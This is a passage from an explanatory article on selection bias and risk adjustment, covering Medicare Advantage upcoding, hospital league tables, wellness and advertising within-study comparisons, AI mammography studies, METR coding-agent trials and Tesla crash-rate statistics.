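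Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, separated the effect of sicker members from the effect of higher scoring by looking at the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county, whether in private plans or traditional Medicare. Say a county has 1,000 members with an average score of 1.0, and 200 of them move to private plans. If those 200 are sicker than the rest, the private plans' average goes up and traditional Medicare's goes down, but the county's average stays at 1.0 because its members are the same. If the 200 are typical and private plans give them scores 10% higher, the county's average rises to 1.02. Across the country, average scores did rise as more people joined private plans. Geruso and Layton concluded that private-plan members had scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. The method assumes that the true health of a county's members doesn't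 worsen at the same time as private plans grow. The gap was larger where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated, which fits the idea that insurers need doctors' cooperation to record more diagnoses.

MedPAC projects that in 2026 private-plan members' scores will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The law requires CMS to cut private plans' scores by at least 5.9%, and CMS has never cut them by more. A score of 1.10 becomes 1.10 × 0.941 = 1.035, and with MedPAC's unrounded figures the remaining excess is about 4%, or $22 billion. MedPAC compares people with similar demographic traits and attributes the whole difference in scores to coding, as it acknowledges in a conference presentation (MedPAC, 2026). The estimate would therefore be too high if private-plan members really were sicker than others of the same age and sex, and too low if they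 were healthier.

The insurance industry cites a much smaller estimate of the excess, but it describes a different payment formula from MedPAC's. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, contrasts MedPAC's earlier figure of 10% with an estimate of 1.5% to 2% by CMS leaders, and takes the difference as evidence of flaws in MedPAC's method. MedPAC's 10% was the excess left after the statutory cut in 2022, under the model then in force. Adler and colleagues explain that the CMS figure estimates what the excess would have been in 2022 if V28 had already applied. It assumes that insurers would not have changed how they recorded diagnoses, so Adler and colleagues think it probably overstates what V28 achieves in practice.

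It is fairer to compare the CMS authors' estimate of 1.5–2% for 2022 with MedPAC's 4% for 2026, both under V28. KFF considers these consistent because coding intensity has tended to grow from year to year. If so, the two sides largely agree that V28 removed most of the 2022 excess, and the open question is how fast it will return.

The excess may grow again. Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, point out that it was also about 4% in 2018 and 2019, just after the 5.9% cut took full effect, and had grown to about 10% by 2022. Companies already sell software and training for maximizing payments under V28. From 2027 CMS will ignore chart-review diagnoses that aren't linked to a doctor's visit, which it expects to lower payments by 1.5%. But KFF found that these made up only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022, and insurers may get better at linking chart-review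 diagnoses to visits.

A uniform cut also applies to plans with very different levels of extra coding. MedPAC estimates that 16% of private-plan members in 2024 were in plans that lost more from the cut than they had gained from extra coding. Eight organisations had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) estimates that extra coding brought insurers $33 billion in 2021, 42% of which went to UnitedHealth.

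Coding intensity can distort safety comparisons as well as payments, because an organisation that records more risk factors appears to have achieved its results with riskier people. When MedPAC measures favourable selection, it avoids part of this problem by using people's risk scores from traditional Medicare, before a private plan could add to them.

### People whose care costs more than the formula pays

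Some groups consistently cost more than their scores predict, and insurers lose money on them. In *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, Zink and Rose (2019) studied one such group, people with mental illness or substance use disorders. They predicted 2016 spending for 100,000 privately insured working-age adults from age, sex, and 2015 diagnoses grouped into Medicare's categories. People with these disorders cost $11,520 on average. The standard regression predicted $1,872 too little for them, a predictive ratio of 0.84, and $293 too much for everyone else.

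This is partly because the payment categories cover only some psychiatric diagnoses. A broader classification identified 13.8% of the sample as having a mental illness or substance use disorder, but the HCC categories identified only 2.6%. The formula therefore scored many of the people they missed as if they had no psychiatric condition.

Zink and Rose then refitted the regression with an added requirement that average predicted spending for this group equal its average actual spending. The shortfall shrank to $46 per person, while R² fell only from 12.9% to 12.4%. So a formula can be badly wrong about one person in seven with almost no effect on R², the usual measure of accuracy. But the requirement works by raising the coefficients on recorded psychiatric conditions (the one for schizophrenia nearly tripled), so the group's average comes out right even if insurers are now overpaid for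 some people in it and still underpaid for others. In simulations with a badly specified equation, the same requirement often seriously reduced overall accuracy.

Shortfalls can be much larger for groups defined by several conditions. Zink and Rose (2021), in *Identifying Undercompensated Groups Defined by Multiple Attributes in Risk Adjustment*, looked for such groups without naming them in advance. They calculated each person's prediction error, then used a random forest, a method that repeatedly splits people into subgroups, to find combinations of age, sex and twelve chronic conditions with large errors. In the formula for the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, the most underpaid groups with multiple conditions had average shortfalls of $10,000 to $29,600 a person. People with asthma, heart disease and a mental health or substance use disorder had shortfalls of up to $12,000,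 more than the sum of the average shortfalls for the three conditions. The same search found no group that Medicare's formula consistently underpaid or overpaid over three years, but it covered only combinations of age, sex and those twelve conditions.

### Two traps from hospital league tables

Analysts compare hospitals by dividing the number of deaths at each one by the number a risk model predicts for the same patients. This observed-to-expected ratio is 1 when deaths match the prediction, and lower is better. The ratio can be misleading even when the analyst has detailed records.

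Risk adjustment can fail by adjusting for something the hospital caused. Suppose two hospitals each admit 1,000 similar patients. Patients who catch pneumonia on the ward have a 20% chance of dying, and the others have a 2% chance. The cleaner hospital infects 10 patients and has 990 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.20 = 21.8 deaths on average. The dirtier one infects 100 and has 900 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.20 = 38. If the model treats pneumonia as an illness patients had on arrival, it predicts 21.8 deaths at one hospital and 38 at the other. Both then have a ratio of actual to predicted deaths of 1, which hides the extra deaths from infections at the dirtier hospital. As with cholesterol and hormone therapy, the model should adjust only for what patients had beforehand, if the hospitals record it.

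The other mistake is to assume that a risk factor means the same thing everywhere. Suppose that 4% of patients admitted through emergency departments die nationally, but one hospital admits many whom other hospitals would send home, so only 2% of its emergency patients would die with ordinary care. For every 1,000 of these patients, the model predicts 40 deaths and 20 occur. The hospital's ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 0.5, even though its care is ordinary.

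In *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009) tested whether each risk factor had the same relationship with death at four hospitals in the English West Midlands. The hospitals' adjusted death rates ranged from 12% below expectation to 40% above. Several factors did not have the same relationship with death at all four. Differences in admission practice could plausibly explain this for emergency admission, and differences in record-keeping could explain it for an index of patients' other illnesses. When a factor's meaning varies between hospitals, adjusting for it can make a comparison more biased than leaving it out.

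### When surgeons know their results will be published

Around 1990, New York began publishing death rates from heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how sick the patients were, and Pennsylvania soon followed. Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, reported that risk-adjusted mortality fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. But surgeons had also started recording more risk factors. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the share of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease more than doubled between 1989 and 1991, a much faster rise than one would expect from changes in the patients themselves.

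Surgeons could also improve their figures by declining to operate on patients who were sicker than the risk model could detect. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested for this in *Is More Information Better?*, using national records of older Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in states that published no such figures. They followed heart-attack patients as well as bypass patients, because surgeons cannot choose who has a heart attack. They measured how sick each group was by its use of hospitals in the year before admission.

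After publication began, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, while heart-attack patients did not. Surgeons were therefore choosing healthier patients from a population whose health had not improved. They performed more operations, but the additional ones went to less severely ill people. Dranove and colleagues also found that patients went to hospitals better suited to their condition, but this benefit didn't offset the harm. Among heart-attack patients as a whole, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest.

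The study covers only the first few years, and Dranove and colleagues limit their conclusion to the short run. Their choice of which patients to follow matters more than the length of the study. The published death rates covered only people who had surgery, so a patient who died after a surgeon refused to operate did not count against anyone's record.

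## Randomised trials set beside comparisons of people who chose

Risk adjustment corrects only for what somebody recorded, and the adjusted figures don't show how much bias remains. Researchers can measure that bias with a randomised trial. They run the trial, then analyse the same people as if nobody had been randomly assigned, comparing those who chose to use the product with those who didn't. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the second is biased, and the difference shows by how much. Economists call this a within-study comparison. Robert LaLonde made one in 1986 for a job training programme, and other researchers have since applied the idea to health programmes, advertising and social media.

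### A workplace wellness programme

Many employers offer health checks, exercise classes and help quitting smoking, hoping to lower medical bills. Jones, Molitor and Reif tested such a programme at the University of Illinois in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* They invited 12,459 employees to join the study, and 4,834 joined by completing a survey. A lottery gave 3,300 of them access to the programme, with cash rewards for taking part, and excluded the other 1,534. Of those with access, 56% became participants by completing a health screening and a questionnaire about their habits.

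Participants already differed from their colleagues before the programme began. Over the previous 13 months, their medical costs had averaged $115 a month less than those of people who turned the offer down, compared with an average of $479 across both groups. They also went to the gym more often and were more likely to have run in a local race, but they had taken more sick leave. The programme didn't simply attract the healthiest people, since employees with no medical costs were less likely to take part, as were those with very high costs.

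In the study's early figures, reported by the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, 12% of the randomised control group left their jobs in the first year, compared with 10.8% of employees given access to the programme, whether or not they took part. Among those with access, 15.4% of non-participants left, compared with 7.2% of participants. An employer who compared only participants with non-participants might conclude that the programme halves staff turnover.

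These percentages are enough to calculate the number that is usually missing, which is how many participants would have left without the programme. Because a lottery divided the employees, about 56% of the control group should be people who would have taken part if they could. The other 44% would have declined. If an offer makes no difference to someone who declines it, about 15.4% of that 44% left. The rest of the control group's departures came from the would-be participants, whose rate was Y₀:

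0.44 × 15.4% + 0.56 × Y₀ = 12%, so Y₀ = 9.3%

The gap between participants and non-participants was −8.2 percentage points. The programme's effect accounts for −2.1 points of this (7.2 − 9.3), and the pre-existing difference accounts for the other −6.1 (9.3 − 15.4). So about three quarters of the apparent benefit came from selection, and the remaining 2.1 points could be due to chance. After 30 months, the two randomised groups were about equally likely to have left.

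Some of the 6.1 points may come from the timing of the screenings rather than the kind of people who took part. The screenings ran for five weeks in August and September, and an employee who resigned before having one couldn't become a participant. Participants had therefore all stayed long enough to be screened, like the long-standing users in Ray's example of hormone therapy, who had stayed long enough to count as users.

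Jones and colleagues then adjusted for the differences they could see, as an analyst without random assignment would. They had each employee's age, sex, race, salary and type of job, along with survey answers about health, smoking, drinking and exercise, and earlier values of the outcomes, such as past medical costs. They used a statistical procedure to select the traits, and pairs of traits, that best predicted either taking part or the outcome. The table gives the first-year results from the final paper, which differ slightly from the early figures. The trial's estimates are for the effect on participants.

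| Outcome | Randomised trial | Participants against non-participants | The same, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | +$52 | −$137 | −$104 |
| Left the job (percentage points) | −2.3 | −8.0 | −6.3 |
| Ran in a local race (percentage points) | −1.1 | +5.9 | +2.4 |
| Gym visits per year | +0.8 | +3.5 | +2.2 |

None of the trial's four estimates is distinguishable from zero. Adjustment moved every observational estimate closer to the trial's, but closed only between a sixth and a half of the gap. The races show the limits of adjustment most clearly, because the analysts knew who had run in previous years and still found an effect that the trial did not. The spending result is less certain, because a few very expensive patients can shift an average and the −$104 estimate has a margin of error of about ±$120.

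Most earlier research on wellness programmes compared volunteers with non-volunteers, and the −$104 is in line with its findings. The trial's confidence intervals exclude 84% of 112 earlier estimates of the effect on medical spending and absence from work. Selection can't fully explain this, because the intervals also exclude 21 of the 22 estimates from earlier randomised trials. Jones and colleagues suggest that publication bias is partly responsible, and estimate that studies without a statistically significant effect are only about a third as likely to be published as those with one.

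Dr Goetzel, a critic of the study, argued that regression evaluates wellness programmes better than a randomised trial does. Jones, Molitor and Reif replied in *The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study* that regression had given the wrong answers on their own data, but they agreed with Goetzel that a different programme might have worked better.

### Settings that users can switch off

A larger sample doesn't reduce the bias that comes from people making their own choices. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) reports four within-study comparisons at Twitter, each involving millions of people. Each tested an algorithm that was on by default but that users could switch off. One chose which notifications to send to people's phones, another chose the contents of emails, a third ranked posts in the timeline, and the fourth filtered out low-quality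 notifications.

In each case Twitter had run an experiment in which the control group never got the algorithm, whatever their settings. The treatment group had it unless they switched it off, which between 1% and 10% did. For the observational estimate, Milli and colleagues ignored the control group and compared people in the treatment group who kept the algorithm with those who switched it off. They did this in four ways:

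- They took the raw difference between the two groups.
- They matched users exactly on three traits: whether the account was public, whether it had a profile picture and whether it accepted messages from anyone.
- They used regression on twelve traits, including the age of the account and its numbers of posts and followers, to predict what people who kept the algorithm would have done without it.
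- They weighted users by their propensity score, which is the estimated probability that someone with given traits uses the product. If 95% of users with certain traits keep the algorithm, each of the 5% who switch it off counts 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times, to stand in for the similar people who kept it.

The experiments showed that personalised notifications, emails and timelines all increased the time people spent on Twitter, but all four observational methods showed a decrease. For the quality filter, the outcome was how often people blocked strangers who had mentioned them. The observational methods got the direction of the effect right, but they made the filter look 2.5 to 5 times as effective as it was.

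Comparing people who chose for themselves can produce an estimate with the wrong sign. Suppose a personalised timeline adds 2 minutes a day to everyone's Twitter use. Most people keep it and spend 30 minutes a day on Twitter. The few who switch it off are enthusiasts who spend 60 minutes a day without it and would have spent 62 with it. People with the timeline then spend half as long on Twitter as people without it, even though the timeline increases use.

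Milli and colleagues think something like this may have happened, because people who change their settings tend to be heavy users. They also consider another explanation, that the people who switched the algorithm off were the minority who really do use Twitter more without it. In that case the setting works as intended, but its users are a poor guide to how the algorithm affects everyone else.

After weighting, the two groups matched closely on almost all of the twelve traits. This is less reassuring than it would normally be, because the traits describe accounts and give little information about why people chose as they did. They also leave out how much time each person had been spending on Twitter just before the choice. Milli and colleagues couldn't adjust for recent use because people who never switch the algorithm off have no date of choice to measure it from. A chatbot that people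 start using on a known day would allow a better adjustment, although the Illinois analysts had such data and it wasn't enough.

Milli and colleagues also describe a "Catch-22". Companies give users a choice because nobody understands people's preferences well enough to choose for them, but an analyst has to understand those same preferences to adjust for the choice.

### Five thousand traits per person

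Perhaps twelve traits are too few. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, had more than 5,000 for each Facebook user, including interests, past purchases from the advertiser and Facebook's own predictions of how the person would respond to advertisements. They analysed 663 advertising experiments, each with a control group that could not see the advertisement. In the typical experiment, 77% of the treatment group saw it at least once. They tried to recover each experiment's result by comparing people in the treatment group who saw the advertisement with those who didn't.

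They used two methods. Propensity score matching compares people who were about equally likely to see the advertisement. Double machine learning predicts who will see it and who will buy, then checks whether people who saw it contrary to prediction also bought more often than predicted. The table shows each method's median estimate of the increase caused by the advertising.

| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
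|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method's estimate of advertising's effect at the final step was almost five times the actual effect. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook runs an automated auction each time it has space for an advertisement, and it doesn't keep most of the information that decided the winner.

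This comparison tests adjustment but only partly tests self-selection. People affect how many advertisements they see by how much time they spend online, but Facebook's auction mainly decides who sees which one, and it favours people Facebook predicts will respond. An AI company would create the same difficulty if it offered a new feature first to the users it expected to like it. The adjusted estimates had smaller errors for campaigns aimed at a broad audience than for those aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before. Errors were also smaller when more of the treatment group had not seen the advertisement, because the analysts then had more people to compare with.

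Observational studies don't always do this badly. Milli and colleagues cite reviews of medical treatments in which observational studies gave remarkably similar results to randomised trials. They also cite less successful attempts in job training and voter mobilisation. Because the error varies between settings, nobody can use the factor of five from Facebook, or the factor of 2.5 from Twitter's quality filter, to correct a chatbot's safety record.

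### Breast screening with AI

Breast screening is one of the few uses of AI that has been studied on a large scale both in randomised trials and by comparing people who chose AI with people who didn't. The simplest comparison of the second kind comes from ten American practices that let women pay extra to have AI check their mammograms. *Patient Self-Pay for AI-Driven Enhanced Review Program in Screening Mammography* covers 747,604 women, of whom 23% paid. Screening found cancer in 5.95 per 1,000 of those who paid and 4.15 per 1,000 of those who didn't, so the rate was 43% higher among those who paid.

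Women at higher risk of breast cancer have more reason to pay for AI to check their mammograms. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024) attributes 21 of the 43 points to the AI programme and 22 to the higher risk of the women who enrolled. The study's abstract is more cautious and calls for controlled trials to measure the benefit. Even the 21 points may not all be due to AI, because the programme also had another radiologist review the mammogram when the AI disagreed with the first one.

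In Germany, radiologists chose when to use AI, and this time selection made the AI look worse. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, reports on PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women screened by 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose, for every mammogram, between their ordinary software and a viewer with AI from the company Vara. The AI labelled 57% of mammograms as normal. A "safety net" displayed a warning if a radiologist saw nothing suspicious in a mammogram that the AI rated as highly suspicious. A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the AI viewer.

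During the study, the researchers learned that the AI's labels were influencing which viewer radiologists chose. Radiologists could see which mammograms the AI had labelled normal before opening them. Some read all of those in the AI viewer, then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. One reason was that enlarging all four of a patient's images at once helps with difficult cases, and the AI viewer couldn't do this at first.

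As a result, 40.6% of mammograms in the AI group lacked the "normal" label, compared with 46.7% in the other group. The imbalance matters because all but 45 of the 2,881 cancers were in mammograms without the label. If AI had made no difference to detection, this imbalance alone would have given the AI group about 13% fewer cancers per woman (40.6 / 46.7 = 0.87).

The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. The researchers abandoned their original analysis plan and adjusted for the AI's label and which radiologists had read the mammogram. The adjusted rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a relative difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). More than half of that difference comes from the adjustment.

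Adjusting for the label is legitimate here, even though the AI produced it. The AI labelled every mammogram, including those in the group without AI, before the radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer. The label therefore can't be a result of using the viewer, unlike a hospital infection, which results from the hospital's care.

### How overlap weighting works

PRAIM's researchers adjusted by overlap weighting, which also starts from the propensity score, e, the probability that radiologists use AI on a given kind of mammogram. Each mammogram read with AI gets a weight of 1 − e, and each one read without AI gets a weight of e.

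Suppose one pair of radiologists reads 10,000 mammograms with the "normal" label, none of which shows cancer, and 10,000 without it. They use AI on 80% of the first kind and 40% of the second. Among mammograms without the label, they find 18 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 15 per 1,000 without it, so AI improves detection by 20%. The raw figures are:

With AI: 8,000 labelled normal and 4,000 others, with 72 cancers, or 6.0 per 1,000

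Without AI: 2,000 labelled normal and 6,000 others, with 90 cancers, or 11.25 per 1,000

AI seems to cut detection almost by half. Now apply the weights. For mammograms with the label, e is 0.8, so the 8,000 read with AI count as 8,000 × 0.2 = 1,600, and the 2,000 read without it count as 2,000 × 0.8 = 1,600. For the others, e is 0.4, and both groups count as 2,400 (4,000 × 0.6 and 6,000 × 0.4). The two groups now have the same case mix:

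With AI: 2,400 × 0.018 = 43.2 cancers among 4,000, or 10.8 per 1,000

Without AI: 2,400 × 0.015 = 36 cancers among 4,000, or 9.0 per 1,000

The ratio is 1.2, which is the true effect.

Other weighting schemes can work poorly when radiologists almost always make the same choice. If a pair of radiologists uses AI 99% of the time, the common method of dividing by the probability of the choice counts each of their rare mammograms without AI 1 / 0.01 = 100 times, so a single cancer among them could greatly change the result. Overlap weighting gives each of those mammograms a weight of 0.99 and each of the pair's many mammograms with AI a weight of only 0.01. The pair then has little influence on the result, and a pair that always uses AI has none. The estimate therefore mainly describes mammograms that radiologists could plausibly have read with or without AI, and it may not apply to radiologists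 who use AI for everything.

Overlap weighting can balance only what is in the propensity score. A radiologist might open a mammogram in the AI viewer, notice something worrying and switch to the ordinary software. That would move a likely cancer into the group without AI for a reason that the label doesn't capture, and would make AI look worse than it is. Other differences could make AI look better than it is. For example, a larger share of women in the AI group had dense breasts (36.4%, against 31.4%), which carry a higher risk of cancer. But the 17.6% difference didn't change when the researchers also adjusted for breast density, age and whether it was the woman's first screening.

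They also ran their analysis with a placebo that should have had no effect in place of AI, and found a difference of only 0.8%. They conclude that no confounding remains, but that is too strong. The placebo's confidence interval runs from −9.9% to +11.6%, which allows a bias more than half as large as the estimated effect of AI. The check also covered only the reading habits they already knew about, and radiologists may have had other reasons for choosing to use AI.

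A count that doesn't depend on any weighting gives some support to the estimated difference of 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists in the AI group found 204 cancers, or 0.8 per 1,000 women, after a safety-net warning made them reconsider a mammogram they had judged unsuspicious. The second radiologist would have caught some of these cancers anyway, so the warnings probably added fewer than 0.8 per 1,000. Vara paid for PRAIM and helped design it and write the paper.

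### What the Swedish trial adds

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists, so nobody chose which method was used. The Swedish state and cancer organisations funded the trial. Interim results had shown that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

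The full MASAI results, from January 2026, bear on whether the extra detection seen in PRAIM benefits women. In PRAIM, the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women that was attributed to AI included 0.6 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, so finding more of it could lead to unnecessary treatment. A fall in interval cancers, which are missed at screening and come to light before the next appointment, would be a better sign of benefit. In MASAI there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%. This met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse, but the reduction could be due to chance. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, with no increase in false alarms (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

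Radiologists detected more cancers with AI in both PRAIM, a German study in which they chose when to use it, and MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. The increase was 18% in PRAIM and 29% in MASAI. The agreement is encouraging because German radiologists' reasons for opening the AI viewer can't have affected which Swedish women were assigned to AI. If MASAI had found no increase, the first thing to question would be PRAIM's adjustment for radiologists' choices.

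But PRAIM and MASAI don't make a within-study comparison, because nobody randomised women in Germany. MASAI also used a different AI system and used it differently, with only one radiologist reading the mammograms that the AI rated low-risk. A true effect of either 8% or 28% for Vara's system in German clinics would fit PRAIM's confidence interval and the direction of MASAI's result. PRAIM's unadjusted difference, about 8%, is also in that direction. The agreement therefore supports the claim that AI helps radiologists find cancers, but it's weak evidence that PRAIM's adjustment was the right size.

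### Trials that people don't want to join

Women in the Swedish trial had little reason to care which group they were in, but people who rely on a product may refuse to give it up for an experiment. Even the Illinois study attracted an unrepresentative group, since employees who joined had lower medical costs than those who ignored the invitation.

Two METR trials with software developers show how bias from users' choices can get worse as a product improves. Both trials randomised whether developers could use AI on each task. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The second began in August 2025 and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

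For the ten returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. Taken at face value, the new developers' result suggests that the coding agents of late 2025 made little difference.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI and others declined to take part. Suppose each of a developer's tasks takes 10 hours by hand, but with AI half of them take 9 hours each and the other half take 5. AI saves 30% of the time overall. If the developer submits only the 9-hour tasks, a perfectly run randomised trial will show a saving of 10%, which is correct for those tasks but much too low for the developer's work as a whole.

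METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers did not finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This selection is more serious because it happens after random assignment. If people abandon the longest tasks when they cannot use AI, the tasks they finish will make working without AI look faster than it is. Time was also hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

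The argument that the estimates are too low assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt this, because developers' estimates of how much AI had helped them were unreliable. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tests the assumption with METR's data, using developers' estimates, made before random assignment, of how long each task would take with and without AI. AI reduced completion time by 12% on tasks where developers expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. Developers therefore seem able to predict, to some extent, where AI will help more. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying others, partly because it gave a larger difference.

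TFD also roughly estimates what the missing data might have shown. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and the missing developers gained about as much from AI as the person in the study who gained the most, the overall saving would rise from 6% to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, so 20% is closer to a generous guess than to a correction.

Selection is unlikely to be the only reason that results differ across studies of coding tools, because they also differ across randomised experiments. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews field experiments that randomly gave developers access to AI, and their results range from no significant change in the number of completed code changes to a significant increase. The results of the observational studies it reviews range from no effect to a 40% increase.

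METR has proposed several other designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Researchers could set the tasks themselves so that developers couldn't withhold any, but the result would depend on which tasks the researchers picked. Researchers could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would remove some of the task selection, but even fewer enthusiasts would agree to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. A trial of whether chatbots make people lonely would face the same difficulty if the heaviest users refused to join because they might be told to stop.

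METR's other proposals include records of ordinary use and questionnaires, neither of which requires anyone to give up AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time people actually spent. The estimated speed-up was between 1.5 and 13 times, compared with 1.2 times in the trial, where the time saving was 18%. METR treats its figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true gain in productivity is substantially lower. Like Anthropic's logs, the sessions include only tasks that people chose to give to the AI.

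In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI increased the value of their work. On average, they estimated that AI had increased it by a factor of 2 in March 2026 and, looking back, by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. METR's first trial was in progress in March 2025, and the developers in it were taking longer with AI than without it. Both results could be right, because the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed.

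## Crash rates of automated cars and the choice of driver and road

Cars log every mile, and their sensors record when an airbag goes off, so a manufacturer can calculate a crash rate without waiting for anyone to report a harm. But the rate still depends on who was driving and where. The owner of a partly automated car chooses the road and, mile by mile, whether to let the car drive. Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, so the company and its riders make the choices.

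### Autopilot's easier roads

Tesla began publishing quarterly safety figures in 2018. From July 2018 to March 2021, its cars averaged 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than when a person drove with only safety features active, such as automatic emergency braking. Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must keep watching the road, which makes it a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of automation. The safety features alone count as Level 1.

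Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, worked out how much of that difference the choice of road could explain. A study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, had found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which Goodall treated as freeways. Only 30% of manual miles were. In a separate national study, which recorded 3,500 people in their own cars, crashes of roughly the severity Tesla counts were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off the freeway as on it. If the freeway crash rate is 1 and Autopilot has no effect, the expected rates are:

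Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

Manual: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

Ratio: 1.07 / 1.71 = 0.63

Road mix alone would make Autopilot look 37% safer than manual driving, a crash-rate ratio of 0.63. Tesla's reported ratio was 0.57. Dividing 0.57 by 0.63 gives 0.90, so Autopilot's advantage after adjusting for road mix was 10%. Its adjusted crash rate was higher than manual driving's in two of the eleven quarters and about 30% lower in its best quarter.

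The 10% depends heavily on the figure of 2.01, which comes from other makes of car. Tesla's *Article 39*, its 2026 submission to European regulators, gives a breakdown for its own cars. In 2025, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 3.5 times as many airbag crashes per mile off the highway as on it. If that had also been true in Goodall's period, road mix would predict a ratio of 0.43, and Autopilot would come out about a third worse than manual driving. Tesla also puts the highway share of manual miles at 46% instead of 30%, which would reduce the deficit to about 14%. In the national study, however, airbag crashes were slightly more common on freeways, which would leave Autopilot's advantage intact, though the study had only about ten such crashes. Goodall's result is therefore good evidence that road choice can produce an advantage of this size, but much weaker evidence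 that Autopilot's true benefit was 10%.

Crash risk also varies among freeway miles. Goodall notes that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare to exit, which is riskier than cruising in lane, and that some driver-assistance features don't work in rain or snow.

Goodall also corrected for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers, and people that young crash about twice as often per mile as the average driver. Weighting each age group's crash rate by its share of Tesla owners gives 0.92 times the average rate in the national study, while weighting by its share of licensed drivers gives 1.02. Since 1.02 / 0.92 = 1.11, Tesla's crash rates would be about 11% higher if its drivers had the same mix of ages as licensed drivers overall. Goodall applied the same correction to Autopilot and manual driving because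 nobody knew whether the owners who used Autopilot most were older or younger than the rest, so it only affects comparisons between Teslas and other cars.

In January 2023, Tesla revised its past crash reports and merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) shows that the revision hardly changed Autopilot's own crash rate on average. But it raised the rate for driving without Autopilot from about 49 to about 71 crashes per 100 million miles for the same eleven quarters of driving, so Autopilot's apparent advantage grew from 43% to 62%. The revised rate without Autopilot was close to the old rate for driving with no safety features active, even though those features are on by default. Goodall considered several explanations, including missing data, but could not settle on one.

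### Full Self-Driving against manually driven Teslas

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, works on ordinary streets as well as highways, but it is still Level 2, so the driver must supervise it. The European submission uses data on North American collisions from January to October 2025, and Tesla spent several months checking the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or similar restraint. The table compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, and the last column gives the ratio for the same months of 2024.

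| Type of road | Major collisions with FSD | Per million miles, FSD | Per million miles, manual | Ratio, 2025 | Ratio, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 29 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Urban collector (busier town streets) | 162 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Local access (such as residential streets) | 49 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.02 |

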